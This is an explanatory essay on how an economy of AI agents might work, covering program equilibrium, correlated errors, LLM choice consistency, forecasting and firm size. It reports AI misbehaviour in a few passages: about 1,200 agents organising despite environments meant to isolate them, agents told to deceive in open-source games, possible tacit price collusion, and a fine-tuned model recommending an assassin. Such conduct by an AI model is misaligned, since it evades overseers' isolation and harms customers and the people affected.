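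People are still far from being able to control an agent's preferences exactly. No owner can list every situation her agent will meet, just as no contract covers everything. Training one behaviour can also change others. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. When a user then described trouble with a spouse, the model recommended hiring an assassin.

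Editable preferences also weaken the common practice of measuring welfare by whether people get what they want. A candle maker could train shopping agents to want candles, and the agents would then get exactly what they wanted. Unless the agents' own welfare counts, only the candle maker would benefit. Welfare has to be measured by what the agents' owners wanted.

### Code that others can read

People can't read one another's intentions, so trade relies on contracts, courts and reputations. Software can be open to inspection before it acts, which changes what AI agents can promise.

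*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to let the other use their disk space. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs below are common ones for that game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You refuse** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Refusing earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player refuses. Refusing is better in both cases, so two self-interested people who play once, without an enforceable contract, both refuse and get 1 each. They could promise to share, but each would still gain by breaking the promise.

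Tennenholtz has the players submit programs that can read each other. Each submits this one:

*If the other program's text is the same as mine, share. Otherwise, refuse.*

The two texts match, so both programs share and both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other program refuses. The player who switched then gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, an ordinary equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. A person can promise to share and then refuse, but here the program's text serves as the promise and also determines the action.

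The result leaves open which outcome the players will reach. Two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium, and so are some pairs that produce unequal payoffs. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff, which in this game is 1. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has player 1 toss a coin between sharing and refusing while player 2 always shares. Player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 can't do better by submitting a different program, because player 1's program would then refuse and leave her with at most 1.

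In Tennenholtz's model, players use an agreed programming language and run their programs on a shared computer. The programs must always finish running, and the players must carry out the actions their programs output. In a market, someone would have to fill much of the role that courts fill for people, by guaranteeing that the code an agent displays is the code it runs and that its owner can't override it afterwards.

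The requirement for identical text is also very brittle. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other refuse. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a version in which a program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it, and refuses if it finds none. Two such programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that "a proof of this statement would make it true", it can prove the statement itself. The programs' code meets this condition, because finding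 a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

Oesterheld (2018) proposes a simpler solution in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program usually simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. With a small probability, it cooperates without simulating anything, which keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever.

Large language models don't fit this theory well. Even with an open-weight model, nobody can read billions of parameters and see whether the model will keep an agreement. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write short programs to play games for them. Models could often understand such programs. The best one tested, o4-mini, predicted with 88% accuracy whether a program with its descriptive names removed would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. That accuracy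 is good, but an agent that relied on it would misread about one contract in eight, so it would need some other protection.

Readable code didn't guarantee cooperation either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied two-player games in which each agent could see the other's previous program in full. They told some agents to be cooperative, others to deceive where it helped, and a third group only to maximise their score. They then calculated which groups would grow if success led to more copies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the score-maximisers displaced both other groups.

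Agents in a market will usually know less about each other, perhaps only that they run on the same model. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that programs can sometimes cooperate when they see only a measure of how similar they are. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they could see more of one another. Rivals could use the same openness to keep prices high, so cooperation between agents isn't always good for their customers.

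### Counting actors

Economists usually count people or firms as the separate decision-makers in a market. If similarity alone can lead agents to cooperate, it is unclear how many decision-makers there are when, for example, ten thousand copies of one model work for a thousand rival firms, ten to each.

Copies of an AI agent may come from one supplier. If they run on a proprietary model, its developer can raise the price, replace the model overnight, or cut off access for every firm that uses it. If the model is open-weight, the important suppliers are the companies that rent out compute.

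Suppose a thousand firms each use ten copies of an AI agent. Each firm's copies resemble a workforce, since they follow its instructions, see its data and earn money for it. Unlike human employees, they can't resign or ask for a raise, and all ten have the same strengths and weaknesses. But the gains and losses from their decisions fall on a thousand separate firms, so for most purposes it is reasonable to count a thousand competitors.

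Copies of the same AI agent can compete hard with each other if they have different instructions, as two graduates of the same business school can, so being copies doesn't by itself make them a cartel. They may find it easier to coordinate, though, because each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. Competition authorities look for an agreement between firms, but agents that coordinate this way might leave no messages as evidence.

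AI agents running on separate hardware may still act together. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated a case of this from July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had organised among themselves, although they were running in separate environments meant to isolate them. They were working on related tasks for one developer, so the case doesn't show that copies employed by rival firms would do the same. It does show that the number of separate environments is a poor measure of the number of independent actors.

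Errors give yet another count. Hadfield and Koh argue that copied agents may make correlated mistakes that don't cancel out. If ten thousand independent shopkeepers each misjudge the demand for candles, some order too many and others too few, and the candle maker barely notices. If ten thousand copies share Luna's taste for scented candles, the price of candles rises. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent judgments a group is worth:

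effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, assumed to be the same for every pair. When there are many copies, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the number of independent judgments they are worth. Ten thousand agents are worth ten thousand independent judgments if ρ is 0, about 99 if it is 0.01, and only about 10 if it is 0.1. These correlations are illustrative, because Hadfield and Koh make an argument and don't report a measurement. The true figure would depend on how much the copies' instructions and information differ.

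The reverse problem also occurs, when one agent runs on several models in turn. Clark noticed posts on Moltbook about how it feels to change from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5. Such an agent keeps its name, and it could keep its memory and wallet too, even though a different model now makes its decisions. A firm can also survive the replacement of its whole staff, but that rarely happens all at once. A supplier that trusted the agent before the change has reason to check which model it runs on now.

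### Whether models choose as the theory expects

Economic models usually assume that an agent has stable, consistent preferences. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. An agent that instead preferred C to A would be vulnerable to a money pump. Someone could charge it a small fee to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and repeat this until its money ran out. Consistent preferences can usually be represented by a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number.

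*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. The model scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means perfect consistency, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Its choices were roughly as consistent as those of someone who wastes no more than 0.3% of a budget. But choices are less likely to contradict each other when there are only two goods and few budgets. Businesses also often give their agents roles, and *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 finding that models became much less consistent when told to play one, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

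Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. A typical question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A language model gives each possible answer an internal score, u, and then draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. With two answers, the chance of A is

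P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. Economists have used the same formula for decades to describe shoppers, whose scores they have to estimate. In an open-weight model, researchers can read the scores directly.

The models ranked investments consistently and avoided ones that were plainly worse. But irrelevant changes could alter an option's score, such as moving it to another place in the list or adding a third investment that nobody should choose. These changes have little effect on the choice unless two options have close scores. Suppose one lowers A's lead over B by 0.6, with τ set at 1. If the lead was 4, the chance of choosing A falls only from 98% to 97%. If the lead was 0.4, it falls from 60% to 45%, so the model is now more likely to choose B.

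Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found larger problems when they asked for amounts of money. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers $300 for one room and $250 for another. If both rooms are listed at $200, the person should be indifferent between them once the second is $50 cheaper. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how large that discount must be, its answers are inconsistent. Ford and colleagues found large gaps of this kind, and averaging over repeated answers didn't remove them. They tested the models' judgments of someone else's wishes rather than the models' own preferences, but an agent that shops for a person needs to make those judgments.

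An AI agent can have consistent preferences and still run a business badly, because good choices also require skill. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter cites tests, published by Raman and colleagues in 2025, in which almost all the models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Newer models have probably improved.

Economists can read this evidence as showing that the standard theory needs only modest adjustments. Models order their options more consistently than many people do, the noise in their choices follows a familiar formula, and fine-tuning can correct an unsuitable attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster broadly take this position, with the reservation about irrelevant changes.

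On a sceptical reading, the tests measure how models respond to certain prompts. Models learn from economics textbooks, so they may do well on questions that resemble textbook exercises. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results vary with the prompt, model, version and subject, and that they don't show a stable utility function. Hadfield and Koh also consider the evidence insufficient.

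The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different tasks. Present models are fairly reliable at ranking clearly different options but much less reliable at judging how much better one is than another. An agent choosing between a good hotel and a bad one will probably manage. A haggling agent needs to know how much more one option is worth than another, and a seller could exploit it by reordering the options or adding a decoy. None of these experiments followed an agent's preferences through months of running a business.

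Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested was averse to risk, but how averse depended on the developer. A human adviser's caution affects only her own clients. If millions of investors use copies of the same model and don't specify how much risk to take, its default caution could move share prices, and so could a routine update to the model.

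## Why such an economy is hard to imagine and to forecast

To picture an economy of AI agents, a forecaster has to work out how firms, laws, prices and people would adjust to the agents, and then to each other's adjustments. There are several separate arguments that nobody can do this well. Some are stronger than others, and a careful forecaster can avoid some of the problems they describe.

### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

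People usually imagine a new technology by placing it in the world they know, so someone picturing an economy of AI agents will probably think of today's shops and offices with software as the manager. Andon Market is essentially that, an ordinary shop managed by an AI agent, Luna. If agents also did most of the buying, the shopfront might be pointless, and a trial like this can't show what would replace it.

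Factory owners took the same approach to electricity, as the economic historian Paul David recounted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft. The big savings came later, when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. In 1900, about two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another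 twenty years to reach half.

An engineer in 1890 could have predicted cheap electric motors without thinking of the single-storey factory. Going by David's dates, though, a forecaster who assumed in 1890 that factories would stay much as they were would have been nearly right for a generation, because buildings and habits last a long time. Agents that sell software or designs have no building to replace, so the same assumption may fail sooner for them.

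In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes looked a hundred years ahead. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He also expected people to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The world then had its largest war, and its population roughly quadrupled, yet the forecast of living standards held up. Bibow (2024), in a paper also called *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, considers rich countries on course to reach or exceed the predicted productive capacity by 2030.

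The fifteen-hour week never came, and most full-time employees in those countries still work more than twice that. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the distribution of the gains. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the gains from productivity after that. Another possible reason is people's desire to outdo each other, which Keynes admitted in his essay may be insatiable but didn't expect to keep most of them at work. His forecast of living standards depended on compound growth, which he could estimate from two centuries of history. The fifteen-hour week depended on what people would want once they were rich and how they would divide the gains, and he had much less evidence about either.

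### Several places to settle

Even a forecaster who accounted for every adjustment might find that the economy could settle in more than one way. Suppose a hundred suppliers are each deciding whether to pay $1,000 for a system that lets them sell to independent agents, which no firm directs from day to day. These agents are more common where they can buy more of what they need, so a supplier with the system earns $20 from them for every other supplier that has it. Buying the system loses $1,000 if no other supplier has it, breaks even if fifty others do, and gains $980 if all 99 do. With the same technology and costs, there is therefore one equilibrium in which every supplier refuses these agents and another in which every supplier accepts them.

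An early rule could decide whether suppliers adopt the system, so a forecaster would have to predict the law as well as the technology. If a city made its sixty largest suppliers install the system, the rest would profit by installing it too, and they would all keep it even if the city later dropped the rule. If a law instead required suppliers to check a personal identity card, as many Swedish services in effect do through BankID, it's possible that no supplier would ever start using the system.

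The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck in a bad equilibrium. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they disputed the most famous example, Paul David's account of how the QWERTY keyboard beat better designs, arguing that there was only weak evidence that the other designs were better. If one arrangement is clearly better, someone can profit by moving everyone to it. A payment company could buy the system for the first fifty suppliers, at a cost of $50,000, and recover the money in fees from all hundred. This is much less likely to work when two arrangements are about equally productive and differ mainly in who gets the money, as may be true of owned and independent agents. Even if forecasters can't say which equilibrium will emerge, they can describe each one and what would keep it in place.

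### Patterns that stop holding

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas warned against predicting the effects of a new policy from relationships measured under an old one. His best-known case is inflation and unemployment. For years unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments thought they could create jobs by tolerating a little more inflation. But the pattern depended on price rises surprising workers and firms. Once people expected inflation, they built it into their wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

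Agents could break many patterns of this kind. Suppose a bookshop has learned that it loses 5% of its customers when it raises its prices by 10%. Most of them stay because they don't check other shops. If each customer had an agent that checked every shop at almost no cost, the shop might lose nearly all of them after the same increase, and the owner could not have predicted this from years of accurate sales records.

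Lucas recommended building models on things that a policy doesn't change, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology, and using these to work out how people would behave under a new policy. This is good advice for predicting the effect of a tax, but it helps less with AI agents, because developers can partly choose the agents' preferences and may choose differently when the policy changes.

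Some economic trends have nevertheless continued through major changes in technology. Income per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year for about a century and a half, through electrification, the car and the computer. Economists who expect AI to make only a modest difference can point to this record. The record is weaker evidence if growth is limited by the number of people who can do research, because AI agents might relax that limit for the first time.

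### Agents that plan better than the forecaster

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that our models of the world would stop working once something more intelligent than people existed. For example, a forecaster who could predict every move an agent would make in a negotiation could make the same moves herself and negotiate just as well. So if the agent negotiates better than she can, there must be some moves she can't predict.

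Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty, but adds that we can be unsure what a capable agent will do and still be fairly confident about the result. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They could still expect it to play well and perhaps to win.

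Economists can still predict plenty about such an economy. If two exchanges sell the same share at different prices, a forecaster can predict that competent traders will close the gap without knowing how they will do it. More capable traders should leave fewer such gaps, so some parts of the economy might become easier to predict. IBM's researchers could calculate the average profit in their random-price equilibrium, even though nobody could predict a seller's next price.

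The argument works only if the forecaster knows what the agents are trying to do. Deep Blue had one goal and fixed rules, whereas agents in an economy would have millions of different goals and could invent new kinds of contract. People may also struggle to follow what the agents are doing as it happens. Clark expects people to need "translation agents" to make sense of places like Moltbook, and thinks it will take a lot of work to be confident that those agents stay loyal to the people who sent them.

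### Why detail convinces

*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a test of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. Some forecasters estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. Their average was 0.47%, even though the two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing.

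Stories about AI agents invite the same mistake. Suppose someone predicts that agents will do most of the world's purchasing, that independent agents will win much of that trade, that they will pay in cryptocurrency, that banks will lose deposits as a result, and that governments will respond by taxing compute. Even if each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance:

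0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

With ten such steps the chance falls to 11%, although the story may well become more gripping as it grows.

Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, but only slightly if it follows almost automatically from what came before. If ten steps are each 98% likely given the previous ones, the whole scenario is still 82% likely. So a long, detailed scenario can be reasonable if its author derives the details from a few assumptions rather than adding them for colour.

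### A strange society from ordinary economics

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people give up too easily on describing the distant future. Supply and demand, urban economics and research on organisations apply to very different human societies, so he sees no reason they shouldn't also apply to a strange future one. He tries to show this in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

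An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model its cells and connections, and run the model, which would then behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by another route. He also assumes that engineers still understand brains too poorly to redesign them, and that ems compete in a fairly free market.

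From these assumptions he works out a whole society. Employers can copy the best lawyer or engineer as often as they like, so most ems are copies of perhaps a thousand unusually productive people, and competition pushes their wages down towards the cost of running them. An em with a short task can split off a copy that does the task and then ends or retires, which saves the cost of its rest and leisure. The assumptions also affect where ems are located. For an em that runs a thousand times faster than a person, a tenth of a second of experience takes one ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres. Because a signal has to go there and back, two such ems would notice a delay in conversation if they were much more than 15 kilometres apart. Ems that work together would therefore crowd their hardware into dense cities, which would need a great deal of cooling.

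The blogger Scott Alexander complained in a 2016 review that this society isn't strange enough. He argued that firms under such competitive pressure would find ways to edit ems' minds, and then much of what we know about people would no longer apply. Hanson replied that he was describing an early period, and that brains are too tangled for anyone to improve them much for some time. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued that owners would choose the most docile people to copy and treat the ems as slaves. Hanson replied that the most productive workers today aren't especially docile. Much of Hanson's analysis applies whether the ems are free or enslaved.

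Hanson guessed that his analysis would be useful for understanding at least 30% of possible futures if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% overall. He did not claim that every detail would be right.

One of those assumptions now looks doubtful, because agents built on language models are already running shops while brain emulation remains far away. Maximilian Schons, project lead of a 2025 report on brain emulation that Clark describes, estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could be built in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that emulations of smaller brains succeed first. Hanson's conclusions about copying and speed largely apply to present agents, but his conclusions about ems' friendships, family ties and fear of death don't, because a language model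 isn't a copy of any one person.

Hanson handles some of the difficulties well by letting wages, cities and working lives all change together and by deriving most of the details. He handles multiple equilibria less well, because he assumes a competitive market with little regulation and doesn't show why one would emerge. If governments limited copying, as they might if ems could vote, many of his conclusions would fail.

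### Models, simulations and scenarios

Growth models describe much less than Hanson does but put numbers on it. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and firms can create more of them by buying compute. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy absorbs them without disruption, so he treats the result as an upper bound on the benefits. Output in Agent World is

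Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1−α)

K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. A is the level of technology. L is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents, and ω is how many human workers each agent is worth. If there are as many agents as workers and each agent is worth one worker, the effective workforce doubles. With the same capital and technology, output then rises by about 57%, since 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57.

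In Tool World the ωN term disappears, so the workforce grows only as fast as the population, at 0.5% to 0.7% a year. In Agent World the workforce grows with investment in compute. Agents also do research, so technology improves faster, although ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large, which he describes once as "nearly four times" and elsewhere as three times.

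These figures seem not to fit together. An economy that grows by 5.8% a year instead of 2.0% ends up only about twice as large after twenty years:

(1.058 ÷ 1.02)^20 ≈ 2.1

Averaging explains the difference. Compound growth turns a few very fast runs into enormous economies, which raise the average size far more than the average growth rate. In an example with ten runs, Agent World grows 2.6 points faster in nine of them, which is the median gap in Sytsma's results, and 14.6 points faster in the tenth. The average gap is 3.8 points. Nine of the agent economies end up 1.65 times as large as Tool World and the other ends up 14.5 times as large, so the average is 2.9. A few more extreme runs would bring it to 3.55. Sytsma reports some that finished several orders of magnitude ahead, and in a set of 1,000 runs, a single economy 1,000 times as large adds 1 to the average. In a typical run, then,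 the agent economy is about 65% larger in 2045, which is still a huge difference but much less than fourfold.

The result depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can support. Sytsma draws this number from a range that spans a factor of a thousand, and lists it among the quantities with no direct evidence. Lucas's warning also applies to the model, because Sytsma bases the rate at which ideas get harder to find, 0.45, on past research. He notes that this rate may not hold once AI can do everything people can, so he lets it shift by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research. A shift of only 0.01, which is too small for anyone to measure in advance, changes the gap in growth by almost one percentage point a year near the middle of that range and by up to three near the ends.

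The model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter for total output. It is little use for predicting how the economy would be organized, because a billion agents in one firm and a billion agents working for themselves give the same N and therefore the same output.

Simulations can reveal more than scenarios about how agents behave towards each other, as with IBM's price wars and the broken price agreement in Vending-Bench. But someone has to design the customers, the fees and the street, and different designs may produce different behaviour. Scenarios are easier to make and broader in scope. They help people check whether the parts of an imagined economy are consistent and prepare for cases that may never happen. They have no probability attached unless the author gives one, such as the 25% in Dwarkesh Patel's essay on automated firms.

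### What economists and forecasters expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, in a paper by Daron Acemoglu, to total growth of around 30% a year, according to a review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The high estimates generally assume that AI can do nearly all work, including research, while Acemoglu counts only the tasks he thinks firms will profitably automate soon.

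Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the US economy, first without specifying a pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can also run a business as well as a competent chief executive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth for 2045 to 2049.

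| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists forecast overall growth of only 2.5% for the years to 2030, although they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. They expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, and gave these scenarios chances of about 39%, 47% and 14%. The average of the three growth rates, weighted by these chances, is almost exactly their overall forecast. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by less than one percentage point.

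The economists' most common reason for expecting such a small effect was delay, and several cited electrification. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. They expected bigger changes in work. With rapid progress, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

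Karger and colleagues also measured why the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 varied. Disagreement over what AI of a given capability would do to the economy accounted for 16.1% of the total variation, while disagreement over how capable AI would become accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about the AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, because two people can read the same description of rapid progress and imagine AI systems of quite different ability. But a separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher chance while making much the same economic forecasts, which suggests that the economics does matter a great deal.

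Karger and colleagues also suggest that some respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some respondents who forecast very high growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure. The main questions did not cover whether agents would work for firms, for individuals or for themselves.

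Other surveys are less detailed. Grosskurth and Di Battista (2026) report that chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum were optimistic about productivity gains from AI, although slightly more than half expected economic conditions to weaken in the coming year. GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a survey of 45 academic economists whose responses cast doubt on whether AI would hold down inflation enough to justify large cuts in interest rates. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a poll on whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed and 47% were uncertain, while in Europe 44% agreed and half were uncertain.

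### Claims that survive

Some claims about an economy of agents hold whatever the agents want and whoever owns them. For example, an agent that keeps spending more than it earns needs savings, a loan or a sponsor, however clever it is. The same is true of groups. Suppose a thousand agents with $50 each trade only with one another and rent their compute from outside. Their trades move the $50,000 around but can't add to it, and every payment for compute reduces it. The group can keep going only if outsiders buy from it or give it money, and those outsiders need an income too, from wages, property or the state.

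Physical resources set another limit. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030. That would be enough to run 327 million agents around the clock at one kilowatt each, or about 3.3 billion at 100 watts each. The power used per agent is a guess, but a hundred billion agents by 2030 would require either more electricity than this estimate or agents that each run on about three watts.

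Predictions about direction are also fairly safe if we state their conditions. If compute gets cheaper and nothing else changes, agents can profitably take on more kinds of work. If anyone can copy a profitable agent and customers compare prices, its profits will shrink. These predictions can fail when a condition doesn't hold, but then we know to check the conditions. They don't settle much of the economy's structure, because 327 million agents would use the same amount of electricity whether one company directed them all or each worked for a different person.

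## Whether AI favours central direction or dispersed decisions

To direct most of the world's AI agents, one company would have to be able to use knowledge that is now scattered among millions of people and firms. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state would have no rational way to allocate its resources, and economists have argued since then about whether any central authority can use such scattered knowledge. This argument became known as the socialist calculation debate. AI has reopened it because an AI system can process and store far more information than any planning office could.

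### The calculation debate

Mises was concerned with goods that firms use to make other goods, such as steel and machine tools. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Suppose a planner can build a bridge with more steel and less labour, or with less steel and more labour. Without those prices, the planner can't tell which bridge costs society less.

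Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that planners could set the prices themselves. In Lange's version, a planning board would announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. The board would raise the price if the factories asked for more steel than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up. It would find workable prices by trial and error, much as a market does, but without private owners.

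Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought this missed the main difficulty. He granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, the rest would be a matter of logic. But much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman may know that a machine is idle. A central office can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to the decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

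That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why the price rose. Hayek added that even a single mind directing the whole economy would have to give each resource a number that reflected its scarcity. An AI system in that position might therefore still calculate something like prices. Hayek regarded all economic activity as planning by someone, so the dispute is over who should make the decisions.

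### Why firms stop growing

A large firm is a planned economy on a smaller scale. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase argued that firms exist because they avoid some of the cost of making deals. But directing work costs more as a firm grows, because its managers have more to keep track of and make more mistakes, and this is why he thought one big firm doesn't produce everything. A firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside it would cost as much as buying from someone else.

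Later economists added further limits on firm size, including bureaucracy, shirking and skills that are hard to pass on. Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem to come from human nature and may not apply to AI agents. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could train them not to shirk. A firm staffed by such agents might keep growing long after a human firm would have stopped.

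But AI can also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Suppose a bakery makes its own deliveries because each one takes $10 of its managers' time, while finding and supervising an outside carrier would take $12. If AI cuts these costs to $5 and $4, the bakery should hire the carrier, and the firm shrinks. If AI cuts them to $2 and $4 instead, the bakery should keep making its own deliveries. Whether firms grow therefore depends on which cost falls further. Personal agents that bargain for their owners, the subject of a later section, could make outside deals much cheaper.

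### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a mathematical model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* to argue that powerful AI favours central direction. The model has two local managers and a headquarters, which could be the managers of two cafés and the company behind their brand.

The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can cover, because nobody can specify it fully in advance or prove in court that it happened. For example, a manager might spend a month learning what people in her neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, the cafés open and the parties divide the surplus.

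They divide it by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it would add on joining the business, taken over all six orders in which the parties could join one at a time. In the model, the managers can't work together without the headquarters, so a manager who joins before the headquarters adds only what she could make alone.

How much a manager gains from her effort then depends on two numbers. Local autonomy, α, is the value of her effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with the headquarters. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more her effort is worth when the business can direct both cafés instead of one.

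Suppose her month of learning is worth $6,000 to a business with the headquarters, herself and her café. If α is 0.2, it is worth $1,200 to her alone. If λ is 2, it is worth $12,000 to a business that has both cafés.

| When the manager joins | Chance | Value her effort adds if she owns her café | Value her effort adds if headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | $1,200 | $0 |
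| After headquarters, before the other manager | 1/6 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Last | 1/3 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Average | | $5,600 | $6,000 |

If the month costs her $5,800 in lost time, she will make the effort only when the headquarters owns both cafés. She works harder when she owns less because her effort is worth more in a coordinated business, and she receives part of that extra value. Under either arrangement she gets only about half of the $12,000 she creates, so people in the model tend to invest too little, and anything that strengthens their incentives helps.

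The last case in the table is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. Central ownership gives a manager the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2

Multiplying both sides by six gives the condition that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive:

λ > 1 + 3α

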